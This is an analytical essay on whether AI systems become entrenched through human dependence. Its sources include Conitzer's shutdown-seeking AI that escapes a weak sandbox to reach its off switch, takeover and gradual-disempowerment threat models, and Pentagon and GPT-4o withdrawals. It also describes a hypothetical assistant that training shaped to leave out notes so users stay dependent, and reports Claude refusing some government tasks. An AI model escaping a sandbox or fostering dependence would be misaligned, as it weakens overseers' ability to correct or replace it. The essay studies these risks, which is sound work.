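In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being switched off and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments, with the off switch between them. The designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that a system with any dangerous ability, such as unrestricted access to the web, would escape it and switch itself off. A system without such abilities can't reach the switch, so it does the useful work instead.

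Conitzer then considers a very powerful system that does not reach the switch at first. It helps with so many things that people become "extremely (possibly even existentially) dependent" on it, and one day it works out how to shut itself down. People could go back to an earlier, weaker version, unless the damage came too quickly. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, had made the shutdown possible, this might fail too, since earlier versions could then also shut themselves down. Conitzer therefore suggests shutdown methods that a system either finds immediately or never finds.

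Until the system escapes, its wish to stop doesn't make it any easier to replace, because the rule for replacement doesn't depend on what the incumbent wants. A chief executive is in much the same position when they hope to retire but the board keeps persuading them to stay another year.

People may even work against the system's wish to be shut down. Conitzer worries that they would keep enjoying the benefits instead of ordering a shutdown, or would restart the system after it switched itself off and make the switch harder to reach. In one version of the proposal, the operators promise to switch the system off if it does a reasonable job, which means they lose more by keeping their promise when the system works better.

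The thought experiment shows that dependence on a system doesn't require the system to want to stay. But a system that wants to stop isn't indifferent. It would have a reason to make itself easy to replace, for example by helping to train a successor, if that brought shutdown closer. An indifferent system has no such reason, so it would do nothing on its own account to slow the growth of dependence.

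### Protection that other people create

An AI system can become entrenched just by being helpful. Suppose a company installs an assistant to answer customers' emails. It does this well, so the staff ask it to send invoices, then to schedule deliveries, then to check contracts, and it accepts every task. Replacing it would have cost 20 at the start, and each extra task adds 5. If a rival would be worth 40 more to the company, the company would switch when the assistant has three extra tasks and replacing it costs 35, but not when it has five and replacing it costs 45.

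An AI assistant that takes on more and more of a company's work, such as handling invoices, can look just like one that is trying to gain influence. Its entrenchment is passive if it accepts tasks only because people offer them. The company can check by offering it a task that would make it easier to replace, such as writing a handover guide for its successor. If the assistant accepts this task as readily as it accepted the invoices, and does it equally well, it gives no sign of ambition.

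Users who are attached to a model may campaign to keep it, as users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did. The users act deliberately, but the entrenchment is passive because it comes from their dependence on the model, and the model hasn't sought their help. By contrast, an executive who wins over local communities by promising them concessions is engaging in active entrenchment.

The distinction is less clear when the model talks to the campaigners. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help write a petition against the chatbot's withdrawal, and it helps enthusiastically. It may still have no ambition if it would help just as enthusiastically with a petition for its withdrawal. If the campaign wins a guarantee that the model will stay available for two years, the model has inherited protection, because others created the rule that now protects it from withdrawal.

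Suppliers of AI systems may design their products so that customers find it hard to leave. A supplier might store customers' records in a format that only its own products can read, or charge a large fee to export them. The AI system did nothing to cause this, so its own entrenchment is passive. But the supplier created the dependence to keep a position that the customer could give to someone else, so for the supplier this is engineered dependence. If the supplier also insists on a contract that the customer can't end for five years, that is active entrenchment.

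An executive does the job and benefits from keeping it, but when an AI system does the job, its supplier benefits. Entrenchment therefore mostly protects the supplier, which can replace the model behind its product overnight without making the customer's records any easier to move.

### Whether selection without intention is passive

Some systems become hard to remove through a selection process that nobody intended. In the simplest case, customers drop the systems that are cheap to replace. Suppose 100 companies use AI systems, replacement costs 20 at half of them and 60 at the other half, and a rival worth 40 more appears. The 50 companies with low costs switch, so every old system still in use is costly to replace. This entrenchment is clearly passive, because nobody designed or rewarded it.

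Training is a harder case, because it can change how a system behaves. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant based on how often people return. Some versions build spreadsheets with notes that let anyone change them, and their users return three times a week. Other versions leave out the notes, and their users return four times a week because they need the assistant for every change. Training then strengthens the habit of leaving out the notes. After a year, a company has hundreds of spreadsheets that a new system or employee would have to work out from scratch. The assistant never aimed at this, and the developer may only have wanted a product that people liked.

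One answer is that this is passive entrenchment, because the assistant isn't trying to stay. It omits the notes from fixed habit and would keep doing so even if that made the company more likely to drop it, so it passes the test of reversing the effect. On this view, it is in the same position as an executive whose customers have come to trust them.

The opposite answer is that selection can have the same effect as a purpose. The assistant leaves out notes because training kept a habit that brings users back, and training would have removed the habit if it had driven them away. Training can also rebuild the dependence after somebody reduces it. If companies make their staff write the missing notes, the next round of training may favour some other habit that keeps users coming back. Ordinary dependence doesn't adapt in this way. Crozier's maintenance workers achieved something similar on purpose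 by making sure the blueprints disappeared.

The assistant's entrenchment is passive because the definition depends on what the incumbent aims at. But the opposite answer, that it is active, is right that examining the assistant's motives will not reveal why the dependence keeps growing, because the cause is what the developer rewards. If the developer discovers that the reward makes it harder for customers to leave, and keeps it for that reason, the developer has become a supplier that designs for retention, even if the assistant behaves exactly as it did before.

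## Whether dependence alone can make an AI system hard to remove

An AI system that doesn't care whether it continues could still become hard to remove if people came to depend on it. The argument that this will happen has five steps:

1. Organisations give work to capable AI systems because the systems do it well.
2. People and organisations adapt to the systems. They drop the alternatives and lose the skills they used before.
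3. This raises the replacement cost.
4. The cost can exceed the gain from removal, even when everybody knows that the system has a fault.
5. The cost falls on people who are able to delay or block the removal.

None of these steps depends on the system's goals or requires it to do anything except its job. If they all hold, the system is passively entrenched.

An organisation that decides alone and would bear the whole burden of removing a faulty system may keep it because of the first four steps. The fifth step matters when the burden falls on several parties, or on someone other than the party that wants the system removed. For example, a regulator may want hospitals to stop using a system, but the hospitals would have to manage without it.

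### Where the argument comes from

The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He urged people to destroy every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. A treatise in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) claims that people who lost all their machines, and the knowledge to build new ones, would die out within six weeks.

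David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Suppose replacing an AI system costs 10 when a company installs it and 15 more with each year of use, and that a fault makes replacing it worth 50. The company will replace the system if the fault comes to light after two years, when replacement costs 40, but not after three, when it costs 55.

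Several recent works apply this reasoning to AI, and AI safety writers have coined the word "un-unpluggability" for the result. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that people will willingly hand important systems over to AI and then find it too costly to take them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and government in this way, without AI systems scheming or seizing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

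These works are mainly about catastrophe. The five steps support a more modest conclusion, that an organisation may keep an AI system it would rather replace.

### Why organisations hand over the work

In 2016, Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. MIRI cites this as an example of a gain that soon becomes standard and that nobody wants to give up. MIRI's essay also imagines two investment firms with equally good trading systems, only one of which employs a team to check every recommendation. If the systems reliably beat human traders, the firm that follows its system without checking earns much more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind. They add that employing people brings taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI.

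The trading example assumes that the AI is reliably better, which organisations often find hard to establish. Colonoscopy is a good example because researchers have tested AI for it in dozens of trials. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera while the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. But when Zhou's unit at Stanford tried such a tool for three months, the rate was 40.1 per cent with it and 41.8 per cent without, and the unit stopped using it. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of new methods for finding the disease early,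 no randomised trial has yet shown that these tools reduce cancers or deaths.

Organisations do reject some AI systems, and they can do so easily after a short trial, before much else relies on them. The argument depends only on the claim, which is hard to dispute, that some systems pass the trial, or never face one, and go on to do important work.

### Whether people lose the skill to work without AI

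The best-known evidence of skill loss also comes from colonoscopy. Four Polish centres introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. If using AI had weakened the endoscopists' own skill, they should have found less in the later examinations.

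The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but Zhou notes that this second drop was not statistically significant and that the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

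The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning endoscopists to use AI or not, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against attributing the drop to AI alone. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

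Women made up 62 per cent of the earlier group of patients and 55 per cent of the later one. The endoscopists were more likely to find adenomas in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate, but the rate fell. The researchers still found a clear drop after adjusting for such differences between the groups, though they could not adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

Doctors also disagree about what the drop would mean if AI did cause it. In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Endoscopists with a reliable tool may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI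 is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

A hospital that wants to remove the AI faces much the same problem whether its doctors have lost a skill or redirected their effort, because either way they are out of practice at the part of the job that the AI was doing.

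*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what happens after removal. In this Norwegian trial, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require laboratory results. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

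Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only temporarily. Their figures for experienced endoscopists are evidence against a lasting drop as large as the one in Poland. The odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), while the Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The comparison is rough because the studies measured different things and the intervals overlap.

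A third study, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), also found no general decline. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists for three years. Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided work, while those who had been less good stayed about the same. But people improve with practice over three years anyway, so the study can't rule out that AI slowed their improvement.

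This evidence gives little reason to think that people quickly and permanently lose a skill they already have. But most of the Norwegian endoscopists had probably used AI for less than a year, and even the less experienced ones had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. In another letter on the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may learn to look for the AI's marks and never develop a good way of searching on their own.

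An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its staff does. Suppose a hospital has 20 endoscopists who can work well without AI, two of them retire each year, and every recruit has trained only with AI. After five years ten of the original 20 are left, and after ten years there are none. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process that begins earlier, when firms and workers expect AI to take over a task and so invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. The colonoscopy trials don't test either process, because they followed people who already knew how to do the work. Losing skills in this way is the more convincing version of the second step, but it takes years, and an organisation can prevent it by continuing to train people to work without AI.

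### Whether AI makes switching cheaper

A company that depends on an AI system can still replace it easily if a rival system does the same job. MIRI concedes that most organisations readily move to a better model when one appears. The essay also points out that AI makes switching cheaper. Companies used to keep old software because replacing it meant converting years of data and rebuilding everything connected to it, but AI can now do much of that work.

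Rivals are also close in ability. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, found that the lead in capability changed hands about every seven weeks. A chief executive would be in a weak position if a better candidate appeared that often.

Even if a new system takes the lead every seven weeks, customers won't necessarily switch each time. Suppose each new leader is worth 20 a year more to a company than the one before. Switching today, instead of waiting seven weeks for the next leader, brings in 20 × 7/52, or about 2.7. If a switch costs 3, the company does better to wait. But it can't sensibly wait forever, because after four changes of leader its old system is worth 80 a year less than the best one. Cheap switching and frequent improvements therefore limit how far an AI system can fall behind before customers replace it.

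These objections are strong when one AI system replaces another, but they don't apply when an organisation wants to stop using AI for a job. An AI system can convert a hospital's records for a rival system in a weekend, but it can't supply ten experienced endoscopists. Organisations also tend to give each better system more work, which leaves more for people to relearn.

Doing without AI can also become harder because of what others do. Kulveit and colleagues expect that taking part in culture without AI will become harder as more of culture passes through AI systems, and they compare this with needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. The same could happen in business. If a company's customers all start using AI purchasing systems that require a quote within seconds, the company can't go back to quoting by hand, even if its sales staff still know how.

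### When a known fault is not enough

A MIRI essay describes a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Removing the AI would mean letting 100 more people die each week, so the essay concludes that "it's never acceptable to go backwards". But this hospital keeps its AI because the AI is better, which isn't entrenchment. The example would show entrenchment only if the hospital's staff had also lost skill.

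Suppose a fault in the AI reduces the number of lives the hospital saves each week by 110, to 90. If the staff still had their old skills, they would save 100 without the AI, and the hospital would be better off removing it. But if they are out of practice and would save only 80, the AI is entrenched, because removing it would make things worse at first.

How long this lasts depends on how quickly the staff recover. If they need 26 weeks of practice before they can save 100 again, the hospital loses 10 more lives a week during that time than if it had kept the AI, 260 in total, and makes up the loss over the following 26 weeks. Over two years, removing the AI saves 520 more lives than keeping it. The hospital should therefore remove the AI if it is planning over two years, but managers who have to answer for this month's deaths may not do so.

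Emergencies seem to be the clearest exception to the fourth step. If a system is sending out lethal drug doses, the hospital will switch it off immediately, whatever the disruption. The hospital can cancel operations or send patients elsewhere for a few days, so it doesn't have to find a permanent replacement first. But those measures become harder to sustain the longer they last, so the pressure to turn the system back on will grow once the immediate danger has passed.

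An emergency also makes a system easier to remove only if people agree that there is an emergency. MIRI expects no such agreement in the case it fears most, because respectable experts will always be willing to say that the latest system is safe. In the essay's hypothetical example, a research team finds a deadly threat that can be averted only by switching off the internet for three days, but no authority exists that every major country would trust enough to obey.

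The essay cites as evidence the US government's proposal to cut off the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison when he died in 1931. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover led a voluntary dimming of the lights instead. The story shows how much damage even a short interruption can do. It doesn't show how people behave in danger, because the tribute would have brought almost no benefit to weigh against the damage.

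A legal order can also force a removal. It doesn't make removal any easier for the people who depend on the system, but it takes the decision away from them. After the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026, customers lost two models regardless of how much they relied on them. A large customer can give a similar order within its own organisation, as the Pentagon did when it withdrew Anthropic's model Claude. So dependence doesn't make removal impossible. But officials may hesitate to issue an order that would disrupt hospitals or banks, just as the officials Lindblom described hesitate to burden business.

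Dependence can also reduce what removing a system achieves. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Suppose a bank discovers that its AI has wrongly marked 10,000 borrowers as unreliable, and other lenders have copied those ratings. Switching off the bank's AI prevents new errors, but the other lenders will still refuse loans to those borrowers. Suppose also that replacing the system costs 40. Replacement would have been worth 70 to the bank before the ratings spread, but now it only prevents new errors, which is worth 30, so the bank keeps the system.

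So the fourth step holds only for some faults. It is stronger when the harm builds up slowly or experts dispute it than when the harm is sudden and obvious.

### Why ten departments may all wait

People who would suffer from a removal have a reason to oppose it, but they can't always do much about it. A patient who likes a hospital's AI assistant has no vote on whether the hospital keeps it, but the hospital's senior doctors can refuse to work without it. For the fifth step to hold, the removal has to hurt some people with that kind of influence.

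They don't need to oppose the change in principle. Suppose ten departments of a company share an AI system that introduces errors into records they all use. A better system is available. If at least seven departments switch, the records become reliable enough for everyone, and each of the ten gains 8. A department that switches pays 5 to do so. What one department gets depends on how many of the other nine switch:

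| Other departments that switch | Its result if it switches | Its result if it stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 | 8 |

A department that switches first loses 5 and achieves nothing. If it expects seven others to switch, it does better to stay and let them bear the loss. Switching is worthwhile only if exactly six others do it, which no department can count on. So all ten stay with a system that none of them wants, although each would be better off by 3 if they all switched.

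Unlike the hospital, this company would come out ahead immediately if all ten departments switched, since the total gain would be 80 and the total cost 50. The faulty system stays in place only because the departments decide separately.

Head office can solve this problem by ordering all ten to switch. If it would rather not give orders, it can ask seven departments to sign an agreement that takes effect only if all seven sign. Each of the seven then knows the plan fails without it, so each prefers signing and getting 3 to refusing and getting 0. The seven may resent that the other three gain 8 without paying anything, but head office could share out the costs.

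Many of the decisions that worry writers on AI catastrophe are made without a central authority. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states will compete to adopt AI for economic and military advantage, so a country that gave it up alone would be worse off and might also fall behind its rivals. Countries can make agreements like the one among the seven departments, but each has to trust the others to keep them. Coordination is therefore a serious obstacle between governments, though a minor one inside a well-run company.

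### One version, one supplier or AI as such

Removing an AI system can mean replacing one version of a model with another, moving to a different supplier, or no longer using AI for the job at all. The argument that dependence alone can make removal hard is weakest in the first case and strongest in the last.

| What is removed | What takes over | What makes it costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One version of a model | Another version from the same supplier | Testing the new version, and users' attachment to the old one |
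| One supplier's system | A rival's system | Moving records, rebuilding connections, retraining staff and ending contracts |
| AI in the role | People, or simpler software | Recovering lost skills, hiring, slower work and competitors who still use AI |

A single version of an AI system has little protection from replacement because the organisation can switch versions without changing much else. Its records stay where they are, staff keep using the same screens, and the supplier may make the switch itself. People can still become attached to one version, and software built around its behaviour may break, but these problems are usually small compared with what the organisation would lose by giving up AI.

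Changing suppliers costs more, especially if the old supplier has made it hard to leave. Close rivals and AI-assisted migration matter most here, because rivals give the customer somewhere to move its data and AI-assisted migration makes the move cheaper. Neither gets the customer out of a five-year contract or speeds up a regulator's approval of the new system.

Neither objection weakens the argument much when the aim is to stop using AI. A rival AI system isn't an alternative, and migration tools only help an organisation move from one AI system to another. Lost skills matter much more here than in the other two cases, because people have to go back to doing the work themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can limit the difficulty by keeping some expertise and an independent fallback, but it has to pay for these while they seem unnecessary.

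The organisation also has to choose a removal that fixes the fault. Suppose fixing a fault is worth 40, while replacing a version costs 2, changing supplier costs 15 and returning the work to people costs 120. If only one version has the fault, the organisation replaces it and gains 38. If the fault affects everything the supplier makes, the organisation moves to a rival and gains 25. But if every available AI system has the fault, only returning the work to people would fix it. That would leave the organisation 80 worse off, so it will keep using AI and live with the fault.

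An organisation that can easily replace AI versions and suppliers may not notice how much it depends on AI itself. A company that has changed its model five times in five years may feel in control because each change went smoothly. Over that time, though, the people who used to do the work by hand may have retired or moved on.

Dependence on AI in a role doesn't entrench any particular AI system. Almost every large company depends on having a chief executive, but that doesn't protect the person who holds the job, because someone else can take it. Similarly, a hospital that can't manage without AI can still choose which AI to use. Switching systems is normally enough to deal with an ordinary product fault, but not if the danger comes from something all the most capable systems share, which is the possibility that concerns MIRI.

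## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn

An order to stop using an AI system tests how much people depend on it. If nobody does, the system can be removed the same day. If dependence protects it, removal should take longer or fail, and it should take longest where people have built the most around the system. The US government came close to testing this in 2026, when it told its agencies to stop using one company's products within six months. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn a popular model and brought it back when users protested.

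The length of a delay is only a rough measure of dependence, because people also put off removals for other reasons. They may think the old system is better, or expect the order to lapse.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model that the US military approved for its classified networks, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Government and military use began in 2024, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, but Anthropic says in a court filing that the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025. Much of the work ran through the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir operates for the Pentagon. Analysts used Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, then used Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

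The dispute that ended this was about terms of use, not the model's quality. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. In September 2025, the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

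Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products in their work for the department. The BBC dates the designation to February and Reuters to 3 March, while Anthropic's filing refers to notices sent on 4 March. Hegseth probably announced it in February and completed the paperwork the following week. Six months from these dates fell between 27 August and 4 September, and the department was still using Claude after that.

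During the phase-out, Reuters found that some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build workflows, or chains of automated tasks. Developers had built AI agents to search large amounts of data and would lose them if they switched suppliers. Maven relied on prompts and workflows created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months.

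In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk received the same statement. The removal took 220 days, 39 more than Hegseth had allowed.

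That is still much less than 12 to 18 months. Saunders was describing the usual process for replacing an existing system, but the military controls its own certification and could presumably speed it up. Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked". Part of the difficulty of replacing the system was therefore a requirement that the principal could relax once its leaders cared enough.

Michael also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". This is hard to reconcile with the BBC report, whose sources said that the department was still using Claude in the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. They described Claude as embedded in Maven. The report does not say that the late use went through Maven, so both accounts could be true if Palantir had already switched and analysts were reaching Claude in other ways. Neither account comes from neutral witnesses,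 since Michael was defending the department's policy and the BBC's sources included contractors who work on military AI, several of them anonymous.

Even the October statement may not mean that all use has ended. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it was not using Claude for "war activities", supply-chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to a second-hand account in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His quoted answer does not rule out other uses, such as office work.

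### Why civilian agencies found it easier

Roughly 100 Treasury engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code. Soon after the order, a spokesman said moving them to alternatives had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The engineers were already using OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and were testing xAI's Grok.

An order required the State Department to remove Claude from StateChat, a chatbot that thousands of its staff use to draft, summarise and translate. StateChat already ran on several models, and a person who knew the system told FedScoop that the order had vindicated this approach.

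The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the government's human resources, was still testing Claude and stopped almost immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services also cut off staff access to Claude at once, but told its technology chiefs to find out what else depended on Anthropic before making further changes. NASA had one Claude chatbot on trial and another planned, and it was unclear whether either could switch to a different model.

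This fits Collingridge's point that a technology is easiest to change while it is new. The Treasury's engineers had used Claude for longer than a trial, but they could keep the code they had written and switch to another tool. The Pentagon's developers had built agents and workflows that needed Claude to run.

The contrast may come partly from who was talking. The Treasury's account came from an official spokesman after the Treasury secretary publicly announced the change, whereas many of the Pentagon complaints came from people speaking anonymously. Developers at the Pentagon were frustrated at losing Claude Code too, and a few of the Treasury's engineers might have said the same in private.

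Agencies also had to find out where they were using Claude. FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories that 20 agencies had published for 2025, and about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's did not, although the department had 100 Claude users. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through a cybersecurity product from Andesite AI. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic. This search is part of the work of replacing a model, and it becomes harder as more suppliers build the model into their own products.

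### What held up the Pentagon

Dependence caused some of the delay, because Palantir had to rebuild software and the military had to certify the substitutes. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay was a sign that these systems "are not just plug and play". Michael himself called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

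Some staff also thought Claude was better. One contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. If these users had been the principal, keeping Claude would not have been entrenchment. But Hegseth was entitled to decide, and he wanted Claude removed, so their preference became an obstacle. That preference may not have lasted, since by September Michael was claiming that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, though he had a strong incentive to report good news.

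Preference and dependence are easier to tell apart when the product is new. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that in June 2026 federal agencies were keen to get Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software. Agencies that had never used Mythos could not have depended on it, so they must have wanted it for what they expected it to do.

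Other people delayed because they expected the government to change its mind. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that it would slow down its phase-out, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Suppose that moving a system to another model costs 30, moving it back costs another 30, and waiting costs 10 in trouble with superiors. If there is a 40 per cent chance of a settlement that restores Claude, the expected costs are:

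- Moving now: 30 + 0.4 × 30 = 42.
- Waiting: 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28.

The agency waits, but if each move cost only 5, it would switch at once, because moving now would cost 7 and waiting would cost 13. So hope of reinstatement delays a removal mainly where replacement is already expensive. This may be why agencies that had built little on Claude left quickly despite the same political uncertainty.

That uncertainty lasted until the Pentagon declared its use of Claude over. In early September, Michael reaffirmed the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised doubts about it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). President Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, twice in the week before the declaration, and praised him in public.

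The war with Iran probably made the changeover riskier for a while, because mistakes are more dangerous during a military campaign. Commanders may also have had no time to deal with a software order. The published accounts do not show how many of the 220 days each cause added. The six-month limit does not measure the Pentagon's dependence either, because civilian agencies that needed only days got the same six months.

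### The maker's lawsuits

The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate case. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the cases for contractors to remain at risk.

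Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government urged it to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing was likely.

Neither ruling obliged the Pentagon to keep Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that even the California decision left it free to choose another supplier. If the lawsuits delayed the removal, they probably did so by giving staff another reason to expect Claude to return.

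The lawsuits were an active defence by Anthropic, and neither Reuters nor the BBC reports that Claude did anything to stay in use. The appeals court did mention that Claude had refused some government tasks, a problem Anthropic later corrected, but such refusals are unlikely to help a model stay in use. Anthropic also behaved differently from an executive who will do anything to keep their job. It could probably have kept the Pentagon's business by giving up its last two restrictions, but it chose to lose the business and fight the designation.

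### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI is the principal in the case of GPT-4o because it made the model and ran it in ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first withdrawing it.

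In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13 per cent showed that the writer relied on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent expressed attachment to it as a companion. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found similar grief in Japanese and English comments, alongside complaints that the new model reasoned badly.

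*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
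| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

Only some of these reasons describe a replacement cost. Losing a working history is one, because a user can build up such a history with any model, given time. The preference for a warmer style is about performance, since these users thought GPT-4o did this better. Complaints about rights concern how OpenAI made the decision. Lai found the language of rights in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15 per cent of the others. This is only an association, but it suggests that a sudden, compulsory change provoked some resistance that a slower one might have avoided.

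Neither study can show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. People who post under a protest hashtag already support the protest, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts. Wu also relied on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into categories.

Posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users as revolting again, but this time OpenAI did not give in. It had announced the date two weeks in advance, saying that newer models had made the change feasible and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

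That figure partly reflects OpenAI's earlier changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out that OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default, so users had to choose GPT-4o deliberately, and only subscribers could do so. OpenAI also confirmed in September 2025 that it was moving some sensitive conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had picked. Most people had therefore spent six months getting used to a successor before GPT-4o disappeared, and the dependence that had reversed its earlier, sudden removal was too small to stop this gradual one.

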